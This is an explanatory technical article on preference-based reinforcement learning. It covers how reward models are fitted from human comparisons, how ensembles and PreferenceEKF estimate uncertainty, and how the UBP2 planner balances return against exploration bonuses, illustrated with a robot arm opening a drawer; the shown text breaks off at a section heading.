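# Active query selection in preference-based reinforcement learning with reward, dynamics and value ensembles

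## What does an agent choose when it learns from human comparisons?

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn a high reward. The reward is ordinarily a number that the environment supplies at every step. In preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), a judge, usually a person, instead watches two short recordings of the agent's behaviour and says which is better. From many such answers, the agent infers a reward that would explain them. This approach suits tasks that people can judge by watching but would struggle to score in code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples.

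Human answers are slow to collect. Each comparison yields at most one bit of information, as Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*. In active query selection, the agent chooses which comparisons to ask for, with the aim of learning more from each answer.

Take a robot arm that has to learn to open a drawer. The *state* is whatever about the situation bears on what happens next, such as the position of the gripper and how far the drawer stands open. An *action* is a small movement of the gripper. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that results when the arm acts for a while, and a *segment* is a short stretch of one, say ten steps. A *policy* is a rule, possibly a random one, that picks an action in each state. The *return* of a trajectory is its total reward, with later rewards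 usually counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

Two more tools help the agent look ahead. A *value function* gives a policy's expected return from a given state. It is high when the gripper is holding the handle, even though the drawer is still shut. A *dynamics model* learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, so the agent can simulate a pull before making one. Methods that learn a dynamics model are called "model-based", and the rest are "model-free".

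Every reinforcement learner must choose between exploitation and exploration. An arm that has found some reward in touching the handle can keep touching it (exploitation), or it can try hooking the handle and leaning back, which may be far better or may achieve nothing (exploration). PbRL complicates this choice because the agent doesn't immediately see the reward for trying something new, as an ordinary agent would. It sees only where the action leads, and the reward stays unknown until a judge has compared a segment containing that action, or one similar enough for the reward model to generalise.

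### From answers to a reward model

The reward model is usually a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a number. To fit it to answers one needs an assumption about how reward produces them, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model: the log-odds of preferring one segment equal the difference in summed reward. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the sums over segments A and B, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

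Suppose that in segment A the gripper closes on the handle and pulls it out a little, while in segment B the gripper hovers beside the handle. The current reward model gives A a total reward of 3.2 and B 2.0, a difference of 1.2, so the predicted probability that the judge prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1.2})$, or about 0.77. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

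Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\sum \big[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y) \log P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

with $y = 1$ if the judge preferred A, $y = 0$ if B, and $y = 1/2$ for a tie. In the example, an answer of A adds 0.26 to the loss and an answer of B adds 1.46. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference $R_A - R_B$ is $P(A \succ B) - y$, so the surprising answer also moves the model more than three times as hard. Note that the label attaches to the sum. Nothing in the judge's answer marks out which of the ten steps made A better, and the model can only work that out from many segments that share some steps and differ in others.

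People sometimes pick the wrong segment by mistake, and under the plain formula a single mistake can add a lot to the loss. If two segments differ by 10 in summed reward, the formula gives the wrong answer a probability of about 0.00005, so one careless click adds about 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The probability of any answer then never falls below 0.05, and a single mistake adds at most about 3 to the loss. Bıyık and colleagues use a different response curve, the cumulative normal distribution, which also depends only on the difference in reward.

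### What comparisons leave open

Because the predicted answers depend only on differences in total reward, labels on segments of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to the reward of every step. Adding 0.5 per step changes the totals in the example to 8.2 and 7.0, but the difference is still 1.2 and every predicted answer is the same. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) give this as one reason why standard algorithms such as Q-learning do not carry over. These algorithms need unbiased estimates of value, and an offset in the reward biases those estimates without changing the preferences. In practice, researchers fix the offset by convention. Christiano and colleagues rescale the learned reward to have mean zero and constant spread, while Bıyık and colleagues set it to zero at an arbitrary point.

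*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether the ambiguity matters. The ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all the reward functions that would produce the same data, even in unlimited quantity, lead to the same result for that purpose. When the purpose is to find a good policy, a fair amount of ambiguity is harmless, because quite different rewards can share their optimal policies. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant does not change which policy is best, and neither does *potential shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero wherever an episode ends.

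The constant offset passes this test if all episodes have the same length, since it then raises every policy's return by the same amount. It fails if episodes can end early, because an arm that earns an extra 0.5 per step can then increase its return by waiting in front of the drawer.

The judge's noise helps the agent learn the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward in the example raises the predicted probability from 0.77 to 0.92, so the frequency of answers determines the scale, provided the judge errs in the way that Bradley–Terry assumes. A judge who never errs reveals only the order, which can be too little, as an example from Xu and colleagues shows. Adapted to the drawer, one policy yanks the handle and earns a return of 1 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, while another nudges the drawer and earns 0.01 every time. The yanking policy is ten times better on average, but a flawless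 judge who compares one trajectory from each will prefer the nudge nine times out of ten. They also prove that under such noiseless comparisons, preferences between policies can form a cycle, leaving no best policy.

At best, PbRL can therefore recover a reward from the group that the answers cannot distinguish. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a work on planning under uncertainty, calls this the proxy reward and states its theory in terms of it. The ambiguity also affects which queries are useful. If two candidate rewards lead to the same behaviour, a label that separates them is wasted, at least for an agent whose only aim is to open the drawer.

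### Two choices

An agent that learns from human comparisons chooses which trajectories to generate and which pairs of recorded segments to show the human judge. These choices are separate, so a method can make one carefully and the other at random.

The algorithm of Nabail and colleagues chooses actions and queries separately. While labels remain, a planner picks the arm's actions, and a different routine scores candidate pairs drawn from the stored trajectories and submits the highest-scoring ones. In their simulated version of the drawer task, the routine submits 25 pairs every 2,500 steps, and each pair contains two ten-step segments. The label budget is 5,000 and the run lasts a million steps, so the judge would see at most a tenth of what the arm did, even if no segment appeared twice.

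In *passive collection*, the agent produces trajectories and selects pairs without considering what a judge's answer would add. It acts at random or follows whatever policy currently looks best, then draws pairs at random from the recordings. Early in training the arm mostly waves about in the air, so a judge given random pairs from that period has to rank one kind of waving against another. Better selection helps only to a point, because no pair can show the handle being pulled if the gripper has never reached it. Better trajectories alone are not enough either, because the few informative segments lie among thousands of uninformative ones and random draws mostly miss them.

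Few methods are entirely passive. Nabail and colleagues call model-free PbRL passive in general, which is slightly too broad because it includes RUNE. They cite RUNE and describe it as giving the agent a bonus for visiting states where its reward models disagree, so the agent still chooses trajectories, though without a planner.

Comparisons with a "random" baseline need some care, because random baselines differ in what they draw from. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli observe in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* that there is no natural distribution over queries. Their random baseline runs two policies drawn from the prior, the learner's beliefs before it has had any answers. The random baseline of Christiano and colleagues draws pairs from the trajectories of a policy already in training on the learned reward. An advantage over this second baseline reflects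 only better pairs, whereas an advantage over the first also reflects better trajectories.

### Two costs

Xu and colleagues count the environment steps an agent takes separately from the labels it requests, reasoning that comparisons come from human workers and are often more expensive than exploration. The contractors whom Christiano and colleagues hired took three to five seconds on an average query. At that speed, a person would need between four and seven hours to provide the 5,000 labels for the drawer task, though in the experiment itself a program that read the true reward gave the answers. The million steps run quickly in simulation, but a physical arm that took ten actions a second would need about 28 hours for them and might break things in the process.

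The relative cost of human labels and computing depends on the setting, and the two can be close. For their Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that computing for a training run cost about 25 dollars and that the human labour for 5,000 labels cost about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. The balance is different where judges are experts or where a robot can damage itself.

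A method can reduce the number of human labels an agent needs without reducing the number of environment steps, or the reverse. Bıyık and colleagues select queries from an existing pool of trajectories, which saves labels but not steps. Planning with a dynamics model mainly saves steps, since the agent can reject a bad action without performing it. In their main experiments, Nabail and colleagues cap the number of labels for each task and plot success against environment steps, so a lead on these plots mainly shows that a method needs fewer steps.

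Theory has a measure for each account as well. *Regret* is the return lost, summed over episodes, compared with always following the best policy:

$$R_N = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[\, \eta(\pi^*) - \eta(\pi_n) \,\big]$$

where $\eta(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\pi_n$ is the one that the agent follows in episode $n$. If the best policy earns 8 and the agent's first three episodes have expected returns of 2, 5 and 7, its regret so far is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. Theorists look for regret that is *sublinear* in $N$, meaning that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Labels do not appear in the definition, and two agents that behave alike have equal regret even if one of them asked a hundred times as many questions. *Query complexity* fills that gap: it is the number of labels an algorithm needs to reach a stated performance, for instance a policy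 within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$.

### From 2012 to 2026

Active selection is older than deep PbRL. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was motivated by swarm robots, for which an expert can neither write down a reward nor demonstrate the behaviour. Its agent shows the expert one trajectory at a time to rank against the best so far, so choosing the next policy also determines the next pair. The agent picks the policy with the highest approximate "expected utility of selection", which is the value of the better of the two trajectories, averaged over all reward weightings consistent with past answers. On two small simulated problems, with a program in place of the expert, the agent needed about 15 rankings to match a method that learned from an expert demonstration. Wilson and colleagues (2012) replaced whole trajectories with short clips that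 began in the same state. They kept a probability distribution over target policies and chose queries on which policies sampled from it disagreed, or whose answers were expected to shift the distribution most. Their learner needed a simulator that could start from any state, and they also used a program to judge the clips.

Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks and real human judges in 2017. Because their clips lasted only a second or two, they could gather about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues for less than ten times the human effort. They chose pairs by how much an ensemble of separately trained reward models disagreed, a method they called a crude approximation, and their trajectories came from a policy that simply tried to maximize predicted reward. In 2020, Xu and colleagues gave what they believed to be the first finite-time guarantees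 for PbRL, and Bıyık and colleagues showed how to choose queries for flexible, nonlinear rewards when a few hand-picked features describe a trajectory. Uncertainty-Balanced Preference Planning (UBP2), the 2026 planner of Nabail and colleagues, keeps ensembles of dynamics and value models alongside the reward models. It uses the uncertainty of all three to help steer the arm, but only the reward models to choose pairs for the judge.

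## How does an ensemble show what the agent does not yet know?

A reward network also scores states and actions unlike any the judge has ranked, and the score does not show how well the judge's answers support it. To get some indication of this, the agent can train several networks, called members, on the same task from different random starting weights and compare their outputs.

Suppose the judge has ranked many segments in which the gripper hovers near the handle, but none in which the drawer stands half open. Training fits every member to the judge's answers about hovering, so three members might predict rewards of 0.28, 0.30 and 0.31 for it. The loss doesn't constrain the reward for a half-open drawer. Each member's prediction there depends on its starting weights and the order of its training examples, so the three might give −0.4, 0.5 and 1.1. The agent can compute this spread without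 a label, as *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) points out for ensembles that forecast El Niño. The spread falls as data accumulate, which *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (2023) describes for models of robot motion.

Preference comparisons do not determine a reward function's constant offset, so members of a reward ensemble may differ partly in their offsets. No label will remove this part of the spread. The agent therefore has to normalise each member's rewards before comparing them, or compare the members' predicted preferences instead.

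### Reward, dynamics and value

The three ensembles of Nabail and colleagues show different things the agent does not yet know. Reward members disagree where it is unclear what the judge wants, for instance whether yanking the drawer open is as good as easing it open. Dynamics members disagree about what an action leads to, such as how far the drawer slides under a given pull. Value members estimate the return after the planner's last simulated step, which is seven steps ahead in the drawer task. Labels reduce disagreement about the reward, while disagreement about the dynamics falls as the arm moves, even without labels. The value estimate needs both labels and movement because it adds up predicted rewards along predicted paths.

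Nabail and colleagues derive how the errors combine. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the true value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a fixed policy afterwards, let $V$ be the true value of a state under that policy, and let hats mark the learned versions. The value error then splits into three parts:

$$\hat Q - Q = (\hat r - r) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[\hat Q - Q\big] + \gamma\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[V] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[V]\big)$$

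These are the reward error at the current step, the value error that remains at the next state, and the error from predicting the wrong next state. The middle term has the same form as the left-hand side, so one can substitute the equation into itself again and again. This gives a bound on the total:

$$|\hat Q - Q| \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\beta_r\,\sigma_r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma L\,\beta_d\,\|\sigma_d(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\Big]$$

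The expectation is taken over paths simulated with the learned dynamics. Here $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_d$ are the uncertainties of the reward and dynamics models, the factors $\beta$ convert these uncertainties into error bounds, and $L$ is the maximum rate at which the true value changes with the state.

Small errors at each step can add up to a large error in value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of up to 0.02 per step can shift the value by up to 2. If the dynamics model also misplaces the drawer by up to a millimetre per step, and each millimetre changes the value by at most 0.05, the value can shift by up to another 5. This is a worst case, since errors of opposite sign cancel.

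The planner uses the disagreement among the value networks in place of this sum. The theory assumes that value uncertainty is proportional to the sum, but there is reason to doubt that the disagreement tracks it. Each training target for the value networks adds a reward member's prediction to a shared estimate of the next state's value. In the loss as Nabail and colleagues write it, every value network trains on the targets from every reward member, so differences between reward members largely average out. The value networks can therefore give nearly the same wrong value when the shared estimate is wrong.

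### Telling noise from ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome itself is random, which is *aleatoric* uncertainty, or because the agent lacks data, which is *epistemic* uncertainty. A loose handle may respond differently to the same pull each time, and more pulls will not change that. If the arm has never opened a drawer, a few pulls would resolve the uncertainty. An agent that seeks out both kinds of uncertainty could spend the rest of its training pulling the loose handle.

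An ensemble can separate the two if each member $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, gives the standard split, in which $\bar\mu$ is the average of the $M$ means:

$$\text{total variance} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2$$

The average of the variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means is the epistemic part.

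Another measure of the epistemic part compares whole distributions. One pools the members' predictions into a mixture, takes the entropy of the mixture (a measure of how spread out it is), and subtracts the average entropy of the members. If all members predict the same distribution, the mixture equals each of them and the difference is zero. With the usual Shannon entropy, this difference is the expected information gain about which member is right, as *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows. However, the Shannon entropy of a mixture of Gaussians has no exact formula. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) gets round this by substituting the Rényi entropy of order 2, which does have one. The result is the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

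$$D = H_2\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H_2(p_m), \qquad H_2(p) = -\ln \int p(x)^2\,dx$$

When all members are Gaussian with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, it simplifies to

$$D = -\ln\Big[\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} e^{-(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2/4\sigma^2}\Big]$$

Suppose three members of the reward ensemble predict the reward for pulling the handle. They might all predict that the reward is noisy, or each might predict a different number with high confidence.

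| | Agree on a noisy prediction | Confident but different |
|---|---|---|
| Means | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | −0.2, 1.0, 2.2 |
| Standard deviation of each | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Average of the variances | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Variance of the means | 0 | 0.96 |
| Total variance | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jensen–Rényi divergence | 0 | 1.10 |

The variance of the means and the divergence both distinguish the cases, but the total variance does not. In the confident case, three of the double sum's nine terms pair a member with itself and equal 1, and the other six are nearly 0, so $D \approx -\ln(3/9) = 1.10$. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating classifiers, draws the same contrast for probabilities, between members that all give every class equal probability and members that each put nearly all their probability on a different class.

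In other cases, the two epistemic measures change differently. If the means stay at −0.2, 1.0 and 2.2 but each standard deviation rises to 1.0, the variance of the means is still 0.96, while the divergence drops to 0.36 because the predictions now overlap. If the means move to −10, 1 and 12 with standard deviations of 0.2, their variance rises to about 81, but the divergence remains at 1.10, the logarithm of three and the maximum for three members. The divergence therefore shows whether the members' predictions conflict, but barely reflects how much their predicted returns differ.

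*Active Exploration in Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2024) notes a drawback of the order-2 formula, which is that it favours likely outcomes and ignores unlikely ones. The formula can also give negative values, such as about −0.09 for two members with the same mean when one has ten times the other's standard deviation. *Model-Based Active Exploration* warns of a related problem in worlds without noise, where an agent may waste effort making its members' tiny predicted variances match.

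The number of ensemble members also matters. In the tests in *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020), exploration by divergence beat a rival method when the ensemble had 16 or more members, but fell well behind it when the ensemble was small. Robot learners often use fewer than 16. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), whose use of the divergence Nabail and colleagues follow, trained ensembles of 5 to 10 members in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*.

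### Does plain disagreement measure total uncertainty?

Nabail and colleagues apply the divergence only to the reward ensemble. For the dynamics and value ensembles, they use plain disagreement, which they describe as total uncertainty, including noise. They report that this was enough in their experiments.

Whether an ensemble's disagreement includes noise depends on what the agent compares. If each member predicts a distribution and the agent draws a random sample from each, the samples differ even when the members agree, so their spread includes noise. It also includes noise if the agent adds the predicted variances to the spread of the means. If each member gives only a single best guess, the disagreement is the variance of those guesses, which is zero when all the members agree, even if the outcome is noisy.

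The dynamics networks of Nabail and colleagues are of this last kind. They learn by minimising the squared distance between the predicted and the observed next state, which pulls each prediction towards the average outcome, and the loss has no term for the size of the noise. Noise can still make the networks disagree when they have few examples, because each network partly fits the random scatter in its data and different networks fit it differently. More data would remove this disagreement, so it counts as epistemic. "Total uncertainty" is therefore too broad a name for the dynamics term, and Nabail and colleagues label all three terms epistemic in their planning formula. The name makes almost no difference in a simulator with little randomness, but it would matter with a physical arm and a loose handle.

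### Calibration and shared mistakes

A large spread is useful only if it goes with large errors. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated reward model gives segment A a probability of 0.8, the judge prefers A in about 80% of such pairs. To test this, one sets aside labelled pairs, sorts them into bins by predicted probability, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency. If the predictions in a bin average 0.8 and the judge preferred A in 70 of 100 pairs, the gap is 0.1. The expected calibration error is the average gap across bins, weighted by the number of pairs in each.

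A model can pass this test and still be useless. If the judge prefers the first segment half the time, a model that outputs 0.5 for every pair has no calibration error. Researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), which is 0.25 for that model and lower for one that predicts well. Both measures depend on which pairs go into the test. A model that is well calibrated on segments of hovering may be poorly calibrated on segments with a half-open drawer, where a planner would rely on the uncertainty most.

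The regret proofs for planners require a stronger property: the true reward and dynamics must lie within a known multiple of the stated uncertainty everywhere at once. Nabail and colleagues acknowledge that finite ensembles may not be as well calibrated as the models in their proofs. They also reversed the sign of the uncertainty bonus at test time, so that the arm avoided uncertain plans. Average success fell from 78% to 31% on the drawer task and from 36% to 6% on a sweeping task, but only from 90% to 86% on opening a faucet. They suspect that their uncertainty estimates are useful for guiding exploration but a poor proxy for risk. The comparison is inconclusive because the test with the reversed bonus chose actions with a planner, while the standard test used the learned policy.

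Members can also agree and all be wrong. Suppose that in every labelled segment where the drawer opened, the gripper was also low. A reward for keeping the gripper low then fits the judge's answers as well as a reward for opening the drawer, and if it is easier to learn, all the members may learn it. They would then disagree little exactly where asking the judge would help. A systematic error in the judge's answers has the same effect, since every member trains on the same answers.

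Adding members with new random seeds would not solve this. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) attributes the disagreement in a standard ensemble to random initialisation alone. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates uncertainty due to randomness in training from uncertainty due to which data set was drawn. Standard ensembles capture only the first kind, but it appeared to be the larger of the two in that paper's experiments, which may explain why ensembles do well in benchmarks despite their crude construction. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* calls ensembles the de facto gold standard, but notes that their lead narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated.

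### Dropout and Gaussian processes

Training several networks multiplies the computation required. *Dropout* uses only one network and switches off a random subset of its units on each pass. The spread of its outputs over many passes serves as the uncertainty. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, compared dropout with ensembles on 16 sets of recorded trajectories, using a simulated judge. They chose queries by disagreement, trained a policy on the learned reward, and scored it on a scale where 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward. On a medium-sized maze, the ensemble scored 86, random queries 72 and dropout 53. Across the 16 sets, ensemble disagreement beat random queries on 14 and dropout disagreement on 4.

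These counts need some care, since each score averages only three runs and on many of the sets a constant reward does almost as well as the true one. On the five sets that Shin and colleagues singled out because the reward matters there, the ensemble beat random queries on four and dropout on one. (They write that the ensemble won on all five, but in their table random queries lead on a traffic-merging task, 110 to 89.)

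A *Gaussian process* does without repeated training. It starts from a kernel $k(x,x')$, a function that states how similar the outputs at two inputs should be, and its uncertainty follows from an exact formula:

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_n(x)^\top (K_n + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 I)^{-1} k_n(x)$$

Here $k_n(x)$ lists the similarities between $x$ and the $n$ points observed so far, and $K_n$ lists the similarities among those points. With one observation, a noise variance of 0.1 and $k(x,x)=1$, the variance falls from 1 to 0.09 at the observed point, but only to 0.99 at a point whose similarity to it is 0.1. Uncertainty therefore grows with distance from the data by construction, while in an ensemble it only tends to.

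The guarantee depends on how well the kernel suits the function, and exact computation becomes slow as observations accumulate. The formula also assumes that the data are noisy readings of the function itself. An agent gets such readings of the dynamics at every step, but never of the reward, so a Gaussian process trained on preferences needs an approximation.

### One distribution over reward networks: PreferenceEKF

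*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) replaces the reward ensemble with a single probability distribution over the weights of one network. Its method, PreferenceEKF, is named after the extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity, such as an aircraft's position, through a series of noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is the network's weights, and each answer from the judge is a measurement.

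A filter of this kind stores a covariance for every pair of weights. Zhou and Biyik's reward network has two hidden layers of 64 units, so with a state of 17 numbers it has 5,377 weights and about 29 million covariances. They therefore let the weights vary in only 200 directions, which cuts the covariances to 40,000. To find the directions, they train the network on eight labelled pairs, save 200 snapshots of the weights during training, and extract the main directions in which the weights moved. Each list $z$ of 200 numbers then defines a full network with weights $\theta = Az + \theta_*$, where $A$ is the matrix of directions and $\theta_*$ is the last snapshot.

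The filter keeps a Gaussian over $z$, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. For each new answer $y$, it predicts the probability $\hat p$ of that answer from the Bradley–Terry model and shifts the mean in proportion to the surprise:

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + K\,(y - \hat p), \qquad K = \Sigma H^\top \big(H \Sigma H^\top + V\big)^{-1}$$

$V$ is the assumed noise in the answers, and $H$ is the slope of the predicted probability with respect to $z$. The slope contains the factor $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is largest when the two segments look equally good, so answers about evenly matched pairs tend to move the weights most. The filter also shrinks $\Sigma$ in the directions the answer gives information about. To score queries, the agent draws 100 samples of $z$ and treats the resulting 100 reward networks as an ensemble.

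Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded trajectories from simulated running robots, a robotic hand twirling a pen, and mazes. Each method could select 60 queries from a pool of 150,000 pairs of 50-step segments, and a simulated judge answered with some errors. The score was the log-likelihood of the answers to 3,000 held-out pairs, averaged over learning and normalised. PreferenceEKF beat a deep ensemble of five networks by 0.05 (p < 0.001) and ran roughly five times faster, because it updates on the newest answer alone while the ensemble retrains on all of them.

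Better query selection explains little of that lead. Compared with random queries, choosing queries by information gain raised the ensemble's score by 0.12 but PreferenceEKF's by only 0.01, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). PreferenceEKF seems to learn more from whatever labels it gets, and it was often ahead before the first query.

The number of sampled networks does not explain PreferenceEKF's lead either. In a scaling test with three runs per setting, PreferenceEKF with five sampled networks reached a final log-likelihood of −0.22, against −0.52 for an ensemble of five. These figures correspond to typical probabilities of 0.80 and 0.60 for the judge's actual answer. With 100 networks each, the gap was much smaller, at −0.26 against −0.31.

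The evidence on calibration is thinner. In three runs on one running task, PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods tested, but the ensemble with active queries had the better Brier score. PreferenceEKF is also sensitive to its noise settings. If the initial uncertainty is too large and the assumed noise in the answers is too small, it overfits, and its predictions get worse after a few queries.

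On crowd-sourced human labels, every method predicted poorly, and actively choosing queries did not improve any of them. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the annotators had conflicting preferences, which a single Gaussian cannot represent. Better predictions also did not lead to better behaviour in their main tasks, where policies trained on the learned rewards reached similar returns for all five methods.

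## How does the agent plan trajectories that are both good and informative?

As long as the agent can ask for labels, its actions are meant both to open the drawer and to reach states about which its models disagree. UBP2's planner tries out action sequences in the learned dynamics model, scores each by its predicted return plus a bonus for uncertainty, and uses these scores to choose how to move the arm. Nabail and colleagues built UBP2 on TD-MPC2, an earlier planner that also learns dynamics and values but receives the reward as a number.

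### One pass through the loop

While labels remain, the drawer task runs as follows:

1. From the arm's current state, the planner samples many sequences of seven actions and predicts with the dynamics model where each would lead.
2. It scores every sequence by predicted reward, the value of the state in which the sequence ends, and uncertainty.
3. The arm executes only the first action of the plan that the search settles on. At the next step the planner starts afresh from wherever the arm has ended up.
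4. The agent stores the state and the action, then updates its models, its policy and the weights on the uncertainty bonuses.
5. Every 2,500 steps, the agent selects a batch of stored pairs by a score that also rewards uncertainty, and the judge's answers join the training data.

Replanning at every step limits the harm from a poor dynamics model. If the model's prediction of how far the drawer will slide on the sixth action is wrong, the arm never acts on it directly, because the agent replans five times before taking that action.

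After the judge answers the last query, the learned policy, a network that outputs an action directly, replaces the planner and controls the arm for the rest of the run. At 25 labels per batch, the budget of 5,000 labels lasts for 500,000 steps, half of the run. On the door-closing task, the budget is 500 labels in batches of 12, so the planner controls the arm for only about 105,000 steps. Without a judge, the bonus for reward uncertainty is no longer useful. The bonus for uncertain dynamics could still help, since learning how the arm moves requires no labels, but the switch removes it too. The benefit of switching is that each action takes one pass through a network instead of a search.

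### What the planner maximises

In the notation of the earlier sections, the planner looks for the action sequence with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\bar r(\hat s_t,a_t)+\lambda_r\,\sigma_r(\hat s_t,a_t)+\lambda_d\,\sigma_d(\hat s_t,a_t)\big)+\gamma^H\big(\bar q(\hat s_H,a_H)+\lambda_q\,\sigma_q(\hat s_H,a_H)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the length of the plan, not of the episode, and $\hat s_t$ is the state that the dynamics model predicts after $t$ actions. The term $\bar r$ is the average prediction of the reward ensemble, and $\bar q$ is that of the value ensemble. The three $\sigma$ terms measure disagreement within the reward, dynamics and value ensembles, and each has its own weight $\lambda$.

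The first sum covers the seven planned steps. Each step contributes its predicted reward plus the bonuses for reward and dynamics disagreement. Because the bonuses add up, a plan that passes through five uncertain states scores higher than an otherwise equal plan that passes through one.

The last part estimates the value of everything after the plan ends, using the learned policy's action $a_H$, and adds the third bonus. Without this part, a plan whose seven small movements only bring the gripper to the handle could score no better than one that leaves the gripper in mid-air.

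The three disagreement terms have different units. The reward term is the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of ensemble members. The dynamics term depends on how the model represents states, and the value term is in units of return. The weights therefore partly convert between these units, so a weight of 1 on the dynamics term is not comparable to a weight of 1 on the reward term.

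### How the search works

The arm could make infinitely many sequences of seven movements, so the planner searches them with the cross-entropy method, which starts with random sequences and narrows the search in rounds. It keeps a separate normal distribution for the action at each future step. In each round, it draws 512 sequences from these distributions, scores them, keeps the best 64 (the "elites"), and sets the mean and spread of each distribution to match the elites. For example, if the sampled first actions vary widely around zero movement, but those of the elites are pulls averaging 1.1 centimetres with a spread of 0.6, the next 512 sequences will start with pulls of about that size. After six rounds, the arm executes the first action. The learned policy also supplies 24 trajectories, so that the search has some sensible candidates from the start.

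The agent imagines 3,072 sequences, or about 21,500 predicted steps, for each real movement. With a plan of 11 actions, it predicts about 33,800 steps.

Nabail and colleagues chose the planning horizon separately for each task, using 11 steps for pressing a coffee button, opening a door and unlocking a door, and 7 for the other seven tasks. On their project page, they report that going from 7 to 11 steps raised average success from 78% to 89% on the coffee button, from 74% to 79% on opening the door, and from 76% to 87% on unlocking it. A horizon of 15 improved success further only on the coffee button, while success fell to 69% on opening the door and 74% on unlocking it. On the sweeping task, success fell from 36% with 7 steps to 15% with 11. It also fell on the drawer task, from 78% to 72%, but the standard error with 11 steps was about 20 points.

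A longer plan can connect an action to a later reward, but it also relies on predictions made from earlier predictions. The search must also find 11 good actions with the same 512 samples. The scores don't show which of these difficulties explains the losses.

### Choosing between two plans

Suppose the search has come down to two plans for the drawer. In plan A the gripper pulls the handle in a way the arm has practised. In plan B it hooks the handle from above and leans back, which the arm has hardly tried. Leaving out discounting, the models predict the following:

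| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward plus terminal value | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Reward disagreement | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Dynamics disagreement | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Value disagreement | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total bonus with all weights at 1 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

With all weights at 0 the agent takes plan A, by 8.0 to 7.4. With all weights at 1 it takes plan B, by 9.4 to 8.4. If the three weights share a value $\lambda$, the choice changes where

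$$8.0 + 0.4\lambda = 7.4 + 2.0\lambda, \qquad \lambda = \frac{0.6}{1.6} = 0.375$$

Above that value, the agent gives up 0.6 of predicted return to learn more.

The choice of plan also depends on which disagreement has the high weight. With a weight of 1 on reward disagreement alone, plan B wins by 8.3 to 8.1. With a weight of 1 on dynamics disagreement alone, plan A wins by 8.2 to 8.0. An agent that explores only to improve its dynamics model would therefore reject plan B, even though the main reason to choose it is to learn whether hooking the handle is acceptable.

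### How the weights move

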